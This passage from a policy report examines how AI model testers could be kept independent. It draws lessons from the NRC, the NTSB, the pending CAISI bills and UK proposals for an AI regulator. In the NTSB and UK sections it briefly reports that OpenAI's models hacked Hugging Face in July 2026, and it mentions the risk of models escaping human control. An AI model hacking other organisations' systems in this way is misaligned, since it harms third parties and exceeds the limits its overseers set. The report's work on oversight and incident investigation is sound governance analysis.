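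Three serving officials, however, told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes on their instructions. The officials were anonymous, and Camacho does not identify a reactor that the NRC approved against its staff's advice. Still, their account fits the orders, which give the White House formal control over rules and spending.

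Such influence is hard to prove, as conflicting accounts of one meeting show. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments had tested. Wright said he had rejected the idea. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use those departments' test data in their applications, according to Newsroom America. Reusing good data is sensible as long as the NRC's staff can still question it.

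The NRC also has fewer people to raise doubts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior experts, and hired 59 (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). Meanwhile, two senior Democrats in Congress counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents in the rewrite of the NRC's rules (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The NRC has proposed replacing its requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds.

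In July, Democrats also objected to a bill that would scale down the advisory committee on reactor safety (Patteson 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). The committee gives the public a second technical opinion, which matters more now that the White House can influence the commissioners.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Hanson's dismissal violated the statute as Congress wrote it, but the Supreme Court has since made that statute very hard to enforce. In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for the same three reasons that apply to nuclear commissioners.

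The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. It held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The majority reasoned that voters could not otherwise hold the president responsible for what those people did. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

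The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) treats the NRC's independence as over, with "no exceptions for nuclear safety". That goes slightly beyond the judgment but is probably right. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counted making binding rules and deciding cases as executive power, and the NRC does both. A fired nuclear commissioner therefore now seems unlikely to win a legal challenge.

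On the same day, however, the Court upheld limits on dismissing governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI commission founded in the 2020s could not claim a similar tradition. The Court also left room for Congress to protect the heads of an agency that exercises no executive power. It described executive power as carrying out Congress's instructions "against private parties". That would cover a body that licenses AI models, but perhaps not one that only tests them with the developer's consent and publishes the results. No court has yet decided such a case.

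The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's head. The Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling may also affect job protection for ordinary civil servants. Both issues matter for AI testing because staff, not commissioners, usually write the findings.

Congress can still control how a commission makes decisions, for example by requiring a quorum or more than a simple majority to act. The NRC needs three commissioners for a decision, and all three can come from one party, so a president could fire both opposition members and still have a working commission. Requiring four votes would prevent the remaining three from acting alone, but it could also stop the commission from acting when it needed to.

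### The case against an insulated regulator

Trump's order makes a serious case that independence made the NRC too cautious. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Of the reactors authorised since then, only two had entered commercial operation by May 2025. The order blames this decline on the NRC for trying to remove even remote risks without considering the harms of doing so, including pollution from other sources of power.

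Nuclear regulators have an incentive to be too cautious, because people blame them for accidents at plants they approved but hardly anyone blames them for plants that companies never built. Fixed terms protect commissioners from a president who wants more reactors, but don't give them a reason to want any themselves. An AI reviewer could have the same bias, because the public would notice if it passed a dangerous model but not if it delayed a useful medical model for a year.

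The reactor numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The independent NRC opened in January 1975, so the productive period described in the order includes the NRC's first years. Camacho reports that safety advocates blame the decline on cheap natural gas, a lack of financing and other factors outside the NRC's control. Companies also lost interest in new reactors after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Strict rules probably contributed by making reactors more expensive, but the numbers don't show how much each cause contributed.

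The order also argues that hourly fees reward the NRC for working slowly, but this incentive is weak because Congress sets the NRC's total budget and annual fees cover most of what the hourly fees do not. If the staff spend longer on one application, the applicant pays more and other companies pay less, but the NRC has no more to spend.

Decisions under political control have not always been faster, either. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it went to the White House for review in July and was still there the following February. Judi Greenwald, who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors, told Camacho that the NRC had already been getting faster before the administration intervened.

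Stein objects more mildly in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent, and that this is not necessarily a problem. Presidents always chose the chair, and Congress always controlled the budget. But until 2025, a commissioner who voted against a president's wishes could expect to keep the job.

Congress could have made the NRC faster without giving the White House control of its conclusions. A deadline limits the time for a review without dictating its findings, so a reviewer with enough staff can meet one and remain independent. Setting deadlines while the NRC loses hundreds of employees is riskier, because the easiest way to finish on time is to check less.

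### What an AI review body could copy

An AI review body could, like the NRC, be kept separate from the promotion of the industry it reviews, and this would require no new science. It could also have several members with equal access to its findings, so that no single appointee could suppress a report without the others knowing. The NRC has formal procedures for staff to record their disagreement with a decision, and the two Democrats asked to see every objection to the rewrite. A tester at AISI or CAISI who thought a manager had softened a conclusion could use a procedure like that.

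Voting rules could protect findings even where a president can dismiss the members. For example, the rules could require a five-member AI commission to publish every finding, with dangerous details removed, unless four members voted to withhold it. If no party could hold more than three seats, one party could not suppress a report alone, even if the president fired the opposition members, because at most three votes would remain. The remaining members could still pressure the staff to write a milder report.

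The nuclear regulators' technical basis is much harder to copy. Scientists still argue about the harm from very low doses of radiation, but they agree on how to measure a dose, and engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail. AI testers have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape human control. They have to rely more on judgement, which makes it easier for someone to distort a conclusion and harder for outsiders to prove the distortion. It would also be harder for courts to help, because judges deciding whether the NRC has met its legal duty to ensure "adequate protection" of the public can draw on decades of technical practice to interpret that phrase.

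The NRC also has a licensing statute, under which nobody can build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without its permission. A company therefore has to convince the NRC with evidence that its design is safe. CAISI has no such power, and putting five commissioners with secure jobs in charge of it would not change that. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants under a legal mandate, whereas METR's team works inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

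AI models also develop faster than reactors. An 18-month review is fast for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but a frontier model could be several generations old by the end of one. An AI commission would have to let its staff test models and report within weeks, with commissioners voting only on disputes.

In the United States, *Slaughter* also creates a trade-off that Congress did not face in 1974. An AI commission that could license models would have the strongest claim to evidence from developers, but the president could probably dismiss its members at will. If the commission only established facts, its members would have a better chance of keeping their protection from dismissal, but they might have to rely on developers to grant access. Japan's commission does not face this trade-off, and the American ruling would not bind Britain or the EU if either created an AI commission.

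## Bodies that publish findings but do not regulate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil plane crashes and serious rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It publishes the causes and recommends changes, but it can't order an airline to make them. Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the Transportation Department, have that power. AISI doesn't regulate either, but unlike the NTSB, it has no statute protecting its findings.

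### Out of the Transportation Department

Congress created the Transportation Department out of existing agencies in 1967 and established the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) at the same time. The board was officially independent, but an archived NTSB history describes it as placed within the department "for administrative purposes".

Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation under the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent" from all others. The department regulated transport and ran parts of it, so an accident could be partly the department's own fault. For example, if an FAA air traffic controller directed two planes towards each other, an investigator who worked for the same cabinet secretary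 would have to report a failure in their own department.

The board has five members with five-year terms. No more than three can come from one party, and at least three must have technical expertise. The law lets the president dismiss members only for the same three reasons that apply to nuclear commissioners.

The statute also protects what the board tells Congress (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *United States Code, 2011 Edition*, 2011). When the board sends a budget request or draft testimony to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. No other part of the government can require the board to get its approval first. CAISI has no such protection, so a congressional committee might never learn that CAISI's head had asked for twice the budget.

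### How the party system works

The NTSB has to report the facts and circumstances of the accidents it investigates, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*. It handles about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year with about 400 employees, so it needs help from the companies involved. The board's instructions to those companies, in the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, and its summary, the NTSB's *The Party System*, describe how a major investigation works:

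1. The investigator in charge holds a meeting near the accident and names the "parties". After a plane crash these usually include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the unions. The FAA takes part by right. The others need an invitation, and the NTSB can expel them.
2. Each party sends technical specialists. It can't send lawyers, or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation. The specialists sign a statement that no party may withhold relevant information from the NTSB.
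3. The specialists join groups that study subjects such as the engines or the weather, each under an NTSB investigator. They write shared notes, which every member signs. Anyone who still disagrees signs too, but adds the objection to the notes.
4. The group's leader writes a factual report. The parties check it for mistakes, but the leader doesn't need their agreement. The report then goes into a public file.
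5. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties. A company can submit its own view of the cause, which also goes into the public file.
6. The board's members discuss the draft report at a public meeting and vote on the probable cause and the recommendations. The parties can't speak to them during the meeting.

Until the NTSB adopts its final report, the companies can't comment publicly on the cause. A manufacturer may say how many of its aircraft are in service but may not publicly rule out its equipment as a cause, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024).

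Accident investigators rarely understand an engine as well as the people who designed it, and AI testers have the same problem with models. Under the party system, the NTSB uses the designers' knowledge while it collects facts but excludes them when it decides what the facts mean. The parties also check each other, since the airline or the pilots' union would have good reason to point out an awkward measurement that a manufacturer left out.

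Investigators can't fully separate facts from analysis, because their choice of which broken part to test can affect the conclusion. The NTSB partly addresses this by keeping the sole right to decide how to test a part and who can watch. A fairer complaint is that the NTSB lets the manufacturer's engineers take part in the investigation but excludes anyone representing injured passengers.

The board also has more control over the release of trade secrets than outside evaluators at AI companies usually do. Under rules still attached to a 2010 printing of its party form, a company can mark documents as confidential and object to their release, but the board can sometimes release them anyway after at least ten days' notice. METR, by contrast, could not overrule Anthropic's cuts.

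### Recommendations and compulsory replies

The law, as published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, gives the transportation secretary 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing. The secretary can accept all or part of a recommendation or refuse it, but must give reasons for any refusal and a timetable for anything accepted. The NTSB publishes the recommendations and replies in a free online database. The secretary must also send Congress a yearly report on airline recommendations, including those the department refused or was late in carrying out. The head of the Coast Guard has the same 90-day limit, according to Counsel Stack's *Responses to safety recommendations*.

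This leaves the decision with the regulator. The FAA may reasonably conclude that a new warning device would cost too much for the few lives it would save. But it can't quietly ignore the recommendation, and after another accident anyone can look up the reasons it gave.

By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations. It had closed over 12,700 of them, and recipients had carried out 82% of those, which is about two-thirds of the total even if none of the open ones are counted. This is a good record for a body that can't compel anyone to act, although the NTSB did the counting, and a minor change to a manual counts as much as a redesigned cockpit. Some recipients might also have made the changes without the board's advice.

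### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

On 5 May 2025 the White House dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, in a short email that gave no reason. Brown sued. Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) argued that Congress had allowed the president to remove members only for stated causes, and that the board had no substantial executive power.

Dabney Friedrich, a federal judge in Washington, dismissed the case on 31 October 2026, after almost 17 months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, Friedrich held that board members exercise executive power, so under *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress can't protect them from removal by the president. Brown's term was due to end on 31 December, so a victory would have restored only two months of it.

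The ruling makes it less likely that an American AI commission could protect its members from dismissal by leaving regulation to others. A body that tested models only with developers' consent would still have a better argument than Brown did, because the NTSB can issue subpoenas and enter private property. A higher court could also disagree with Friedrich. But Congress would take a considerable risk if it gave up the power to demand evidence in return for job protection that courts might strike down.

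In February 2026 the Senate voted 50–45 to give Brown's seat to John DeLeeuw, a pilot and American Airlines executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). DeLeeuw's experience is useful to an accident board, but he would have a conflict of interest in an investigation of American Airlines.

The next person dismissed was Todd Inman, a Republican, who said in March that the White House had fired him without explanation (ARY News, *Todd Inman*). The White House then gave reasons, including that he had failed to attend at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called the dismissal a "political hit job" (Fortune, 2026). Missing meetings could at least count as neglect of duty, and attendance records should show whether he did.

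Inman's departure left three members, the minimum the board needs to make decisions. If the president had dismissed one more, the board could not have adopted a report until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The investigators could still have written factual reports, because staff are responsible for those.

None of these accounts links either dismissal to a finding about an accident. The NTSB also continued to criticise politicians' proposals. In an analysis published in 2026, it pointed out that the ALERT Act, an aviation safety bill, would not require aircraft to carry equipment for receiving other aircraft's positions in any of the five types of airspace where the board had recommended it. That is some evidence that the board remained independent in practice, although criticising a bill in Congress is less risky than blaming the White House for an accident.

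### Political direction at two other agencies

In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced its formerly independent research office with a unit in the office of the agency's head. The following June, an official described the effect, saying that administration priorities swayed the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). An administration can reasonably choose some of the subjects its scientists study. But it can also avoid unwelcome findings by leaving a subject unstudied, and scientists who work in the agency head's office are badly placed to object.

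The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in the Labor Department, publishes employment figures on dates it announces in advance. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak hiring in July and large downward revisions for May and June. President Trump fired the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, that day and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. By then the figures were public. The fixed date had protected their release but not McEntarfer's job, and any later head of the bureau would know that bad figures could get them fired.

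### What an AI review body could borrow

A similar publication duty would suit AI testing. A law could require a review body to publish a factual report within, say, 30 days of a model's release, with dangerous details removed. The law should make the technical staff responsible for the report, so that a minister could not delay it by leaving the director's post empty.

The review body could also copy the separation of facts from analysis. The developer's engineers could check which version of the model the testers used, its settings and the records of each attempt, but they would have no part in deciding how dangerous the model was. For example, if the testers concluded that a model was poor at hacking, the engineers might notice that a software tool had crashed during the test, and the testers would want to know that before they published. If the company thought the danger was small, it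 could say so in a separate statement that the public could read alongside the findings.

Governments could easily copy the compulsory reply where a minister or regulator can act on the finding. The 90-day limit would need to be shorter, because a developer might replace the model before the minister replied. The law could also require the developer to reply, which would go further than the NTSB's arrangement with the transportation secretary.

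### Where the comparison fails

The public usually knows when a plane has crashed, so people would notice if the NTSB never published a report. But few people outside the company and the review body may know that an unreleased model was tested. A duty to publish would therefore work only if the body also had to list the models it had tested.

An accident investigator also explains an event that has already happened, while an AI tester usually has to predict what people might do with a model or what it might do by itself. Experts can agree on every test result and still disagree about that prediction. Removing the developer from the analysis prevents one kind of bias but does not make the prediction much easier.

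Publishing findings is also riskier for AI than for aviation. A report about a cracked engine part helps other airlines find the same crack and is of little use to a criminal, whereas a full account of a broken safeguard can help attackers. A duty to publish can allow exceptions, as the NTSB's extra restrictions on cockpit recordings show. But for AI the exception could cover the most important part of the report, and someone other than the developer or a minister would have to decide how much to remove.

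The party system also depends on the NTSB's legal powers. A manufacturer that loses its place in an investigation still has to hand over its records, while its competitors and the unions continue to take part. If AISI expelled a developer from a voluntary test, AISI might lose access to the model. There may also be no other party that knows the model well enough to contradict the developer.

The NTSB's design is better suited to investigating AI accidents than to testing models before release. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, there was an event to reconstruct, and both companies had records of it. An investigating board could have made both companies parties to the investigation, and Hugging Face would have had little reason to help OpenAI play down what happened.

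## US bills to codify, move or replace the testing center

Members of Congress have proposed three main plans for where the United States should test frontier models. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and leave it in NIST. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would keep CAISI in the Commerce Department, but apparently outside NIST. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a separate, mandatory testing program in the Energy Department.

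The table compares the terms of the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
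| Placement | NIST | Commerce Department | Energy Department |
| Head | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints, with no fixed term | The same | The energy secretary |
| Money | Up to $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Up to $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum named |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Compulsory for licensed private auditors | Compulsory, including code, training data and weights |
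| Publication | The director may publish | Periodic summaries of audit findings | A report to the developer and a yearly plan for Congress |
| Power to act | None | Fines of up to $1 million a day | No release without taking part, and fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Expires after | 5 years | 3 years | 7 years |

### Codification inside NIST

The House science committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June 2026, Roll Call reported. Five Republicans and two Democrats had cosponsored it, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Four senators, two from each party, had introduced a similar bill in February, and MeriTalk reported that an earlier version had cleared a Senate committee in 2024.

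The best reason to codify CAISI is that a future administration could then no longer close it just by announcing the closure. Transformer argued that this stability might also attract talent, which is plausible because a researcher choosing between CAISI and an AI company would at least know that the office should last five years. The bill would also let the commerce secretary pay up to 15 specialists as much as the vice president earns.

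The bill gives little support to Transformer's further argument that codification would help insulate CAISI from political influence. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint CAISI's director and could dismiss them for any reason. The director "may" publish an evaluation after any internal review that NIST requires, but would not have to.

One clause could even make publication harder, because CAISI would need a developer's consent to release information the developer had given it. A score that CAISI's own staff measured is arguably not the developer's information, but if they tested an unreleased model, the developer could argue that it had provided the model in confidence. CAISI can download many Chinese models without asking anyone, so the clause would mostly restrict what it publishes about American ones.

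The same clause would stop any government in the United States from using the information to regulate the developer's related activities. This would make cooperation safer for companies. If Anthropic had given CAISI evidence about Fable under such a law, the Commerce Department might have been unable to use that evidence to justify export controls. But the clause would also stop regulators from using such evidence against a model that really was dangerous.

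The $20 million is only a ceiling, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another, but it is twice what Congress gives CAISI now. Transformer's sources said some members wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule stopped them from offering amendments above the limit set by the committee that controls spending.

Transformer also reported that the bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Under the committee's text, the secretary "may" conduct one but does not have to, and it would cover only moves within the Commerce Department. Some members have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments because of Commerce's mission to promote growth.

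### A move within the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It tells the commerce secretary to establish the center but does not name a host agency. Transformer took this to mean that CAISI would leave NIST, though the text would also allow a secretary to keep it there. Trahan's office said only that the center would be "within the Department of Commerce".

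Leaving NIST would remove a layer of management between CAISI and the secretary, which might give CAISI's findings more influence. It would not resolve the conflict with Commerce's growth mission, and the draft would write that conflict into CAISI's own duties by making it one of the center's purposes to speed up the "secure innovation and adoption" of AI.

The funding is a bigger improvement. Besides receiving up to $100 million a year, CAISI could charge fees to large developers and private auditors and spend them without waiting for Congress. The director would set the fees by formal rule, at no more than the center's costs. But the whole arrangement would expire after three years, less than one nuclear commissioner's term.

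### Auditors that developers hire

The draft's main novelty is the "independent verification organization", a private auditor that CAISI would license. The system would work like this:

1. An organisation applies for a licence. It submits its proposed tests and methods, and the director must find that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. Each frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hires a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage, and again every six months.
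3. The developer gives the auditor access to its unredacted records, systems and staff. The auditor's report has to describe any important limit on that access.
4. The auditor tells the director whether the developer is following its own published safety framework, and whether that framework is good enough.
5. Within 30 days the developer tells the director how it will respond. It attaches the auditor's signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.

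Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but they could be fined for refusing access or for breaking their own safety framework.

Auditors would have much better access than private evaluators get under most voluntary agreements. The weak point is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose one licensed auditor has told a developer that its safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate, while another has never found a serious problem anywhere. Auditors know that a developer choosing its next auditor has reason to prefer the second.

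The draft leaves the auditor plenty of room to be lenient. Safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A private firm paid by the developer would make that judgement first.

The draft includes some safeguards. The director would write rules on conflicts of interest, could order extra audits to check a finding, and would have to revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turned out to have inadequate protections. An auditor that learned its earlier approval was no longer valid would have seven days to report this. But the draft also protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee. Perhaps few firms would take the work without that protection,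 but it removes one strong reason to be careful.

CAISI could instead assign the auditors and pay them from the developers' fees. That would largely remove the auditors' incentive to please the developer. But CAISI's director, whom the commerce secretary can dismiss, would then choose who examines each company, which would allow more political direction.

The draft's best protection against political direction is the role it gives state attorneys general. They could request the full audit reports and sue developers themselves, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. A commerce secretary therefore couldn't suppress an awkward report just by ignoring it. The public would learn much less, because CAISI would publish only combined findings and the reports themselves would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

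The draft pairs this role with a three-year ban on states regulating the development of AI models. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Transformer reported that most Democrats thought the ban too broad. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

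### A laboratory outside the civil service

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes adding a laboratory to CAISI. The Commerce Department would pay for it and set its goals, but an outside organisation would run it, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

The main reason to use a contractor is pay. According to the federation, AI companies often pay people who have just finished a doctorate twice the limit for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. A contractor can pay more than the government and offer the freedom to publish, which many industry researchers lack. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget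 of about $130 million.

A minister or president would find it harder to direct individual staff who don't work for the government. But the department could cut the laboratory's budget or replace its operator. The federation also wants the laboratory to support exports of American AI. Such a laboratory typically takes about 18 months to set up, so it wouldn't quickly solve CAISI's current problems.

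### The Energy Department bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Of the three bills, only this one would require developers to give models to the government. The Energy Department has national security facilities and experience that CAISI lacks, but its supercomputing agreement with AI companies creates a conflict of interest.

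The bill requires developers to take part in the program and hand over what the energy secretary requests, but it sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release. If testers found that a new model could plan a biological attack, nothing in the bill would stop a developer that had answered every request from releasing it the next day. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as stricter than it is, saying it banned a model's release until the model met safety criteria.

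The bill could still delay releases, because it doesn't limit how many requests the secretary can make or how long testing can take. A secretary could hold up one company's model for months by repeatedly asking for more training data. Opponents fear this kind of slow licensing agency. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned in September 2026 against rules that would "smother American innovation". A firm deadline for the testers would answer much of that objection.

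Duplication is another problem. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, so a developer might have to deal with CAISI, the security agencies' classified tests and the Energy Department over the same model. Some overlap is useful, because one office can catch what another missed or left out, but having three offices compete for the same few experts would be a poor use of those experts.

Sen. Hawley's office promised "real transparency" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Under the bill, the developer would get a formal report and Congress would get an annual analysis of the results, but the testing would be classified and the bill does not require any disclosure to the public.

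### Proposals for an independent body

In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for a more independent oversight body, which would license developers of the most capable models, audit them and follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. Their later bill gives the work to a cabinet secretary instead. It also asks the secretary to recommend a permanent system within 360 days. That system could include a new agency, so Congress could still return to the idea of an independent body.

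None of the three bills would create an independent commission. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, October 2026) called for a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, and cited the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The proposed commission would advise Congress on what the government should do about AI, but it would not test models.

Other proposals that autumn dealt more with how strict the rules should be than with who should enforce them. In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had sponsored February's bill, under which CAISI would write voluntary standards. By October she was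 calling for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler (2026).

The most powerful negotiators have not settled where to place the testing center either. In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune was working with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in court. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the main fight was over who would run the tests.

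A commission would most clearly separate testing from Commerce's promotion of AI. But setting one up would take longer than using an existing office, and *Trump v. Slaughter* weakens the case for a commission that could block models.

### What a law would have changed in 2026

If the AI Security and Innovation Act had been in force since January 2026, the Commerce Department could still have removed Collin Burns after four days. The bill requires a qualified director, but Burns met that requirement. Its deadline for appointing a director applies only to the first appointment, so Arvind Raman could also have remained acting director for months.

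The law would have weakened the legal basis for the June instruction to stop publishing, because it would have left publication to CAISI's director. Chris Fall, as director, could have told the White House so, but the commerce secretary could then have replaced him with someone more cooperative. A duty to publish would have been a stronger safeguard, because any director who obeyed the instruction would have been breaking the law.

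The bill would have made the most difference to the dispute over Fable. It would entitle CAISI's director to join any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Fall would have had the right to attend formal meetings about the model. The president's advisers could still have ignored the advice or made the decision by phone.

The law would have stopped the administration from formally moving the whole center out of NIST without Congress. It would also have stopped Trump's September order from changing the center's legal name, though that is probably the protection CAISI needed least. It would not have stopped three officials from taking informal instructions from the White House, or required the web page about the testing agreements to stay online.

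The Great American AI Act would have gone further on money and on audit reports, since state officials outside the president's control could have read the reports. But it would have left the director just as easy to dismiss.

### After the November elections

As of 6 December 2026, there was no sign that either chamber had passed any of these bills. The AI Security and Innovation Act had got furthest, with its committee vote in June. Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced their draft by July, when Transformer wrote that it had almost no chance left in this Congress. By September they were promoting another bill, the Frontier Act, and Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on theirs.

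Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House. Zoe Lofgren, who is set to lead the science committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, though she expected it to be the hardest because it had become more political (FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026)). Deborah Ross, another Democrat, wanted laws that would give the administration "much less discretion". Neither was talking about CAISI specifically, but limiting discretion would suit it, since most of the gaps in the codification bill come from its use of "may", which permits actions without requiring them.

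AI safety legislation has some support from both parties and from industry. Dille (2026) reported two days after the election, in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, that the technology coalition Chamber of Progress had asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards. Later that month, members of both parties formed a caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a law limiting the White House's control over CAISI would need the president's agreement or enough votes to override a veto.

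## UK and Irish proposals for a separate AI regulator

The British debate is more about who should act on the testers' results than about where to put the testers. AISI can test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent and cannot stop its release. Several proposals from 2026 would leave the testing to AISI and give legal powers to someone else. Ireland's debate is about an office that enforces other parts of the EU's AI Act, but it also concerns whether a regulator should sit in a department that promotes business.

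### The Commons report of November 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026, five weeks after it questioned four AI companies and AISI. Liam Byrne chairs the committee, which has 11 members from three parties.

The MPs call AISI's work "invaluable" and want to protect the voluntary cooperation and skilled staff behind it. But they point out that cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when public testers and a company disagree about safety.

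According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns before the 2024 general election about reports that some developers had not let AISI test models before release, although they had agreed to do so at Bletchley Park. Google's late handover of Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the same problem a year later.

AI incidents became a concern in the summer of 2026. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what companies had to report after events such as OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

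Disagreements are the hardest problem to solve through voluntary cooperation. If AISI concludes that a model's safeguards fail and the developer considers them adequate, AISI can complain to ministers, but the developer can still release the model.

Byrne's committee lists ten gaps in British rules. Some are missing powers to access models, verify companies' safety claims independently, and restrict or halt a model's deployment. Others are missing duties to report incidents, produce safety evidence before release, and contain models that a company is still training or uses only internally. The rest are missing definitions of acceptable harm, safeguards for irreversible releases, ways for victims to get compensation, and protection for whistleblowers.

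The duty to produce evidence would change AISI's position the most. AISI now has to find a fault in whatever time the developer allows. Under the duty, the developer would first have to make the case that its model is safe, as a company that wants to build a reactor does, and AISI could concentrate on the weak points.

The power to halt deployment would be limited. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. If one of those companies published a model's weights, people in Britain could download them whatever a British regulator had decided. That is a good reason for the committee to explore an international convention, on which it is now collecting evidence.

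The committee also argues on economic grounds that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad. This should appeal to a government that wants growth, but it is a weaker argument for acting on a finding that would delay a popular product.

### Tester, regulator and minister

The committee's summary makes clear that AISI is not a regulator, but does not name the body that should hold the regulatory powers AISI lacks. It does specify that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It does not provide for either AISI or a regulator to report directly to MPs.

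The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identifies a harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute argued that AISI had world-class technical skills but no connection to regulatory action.

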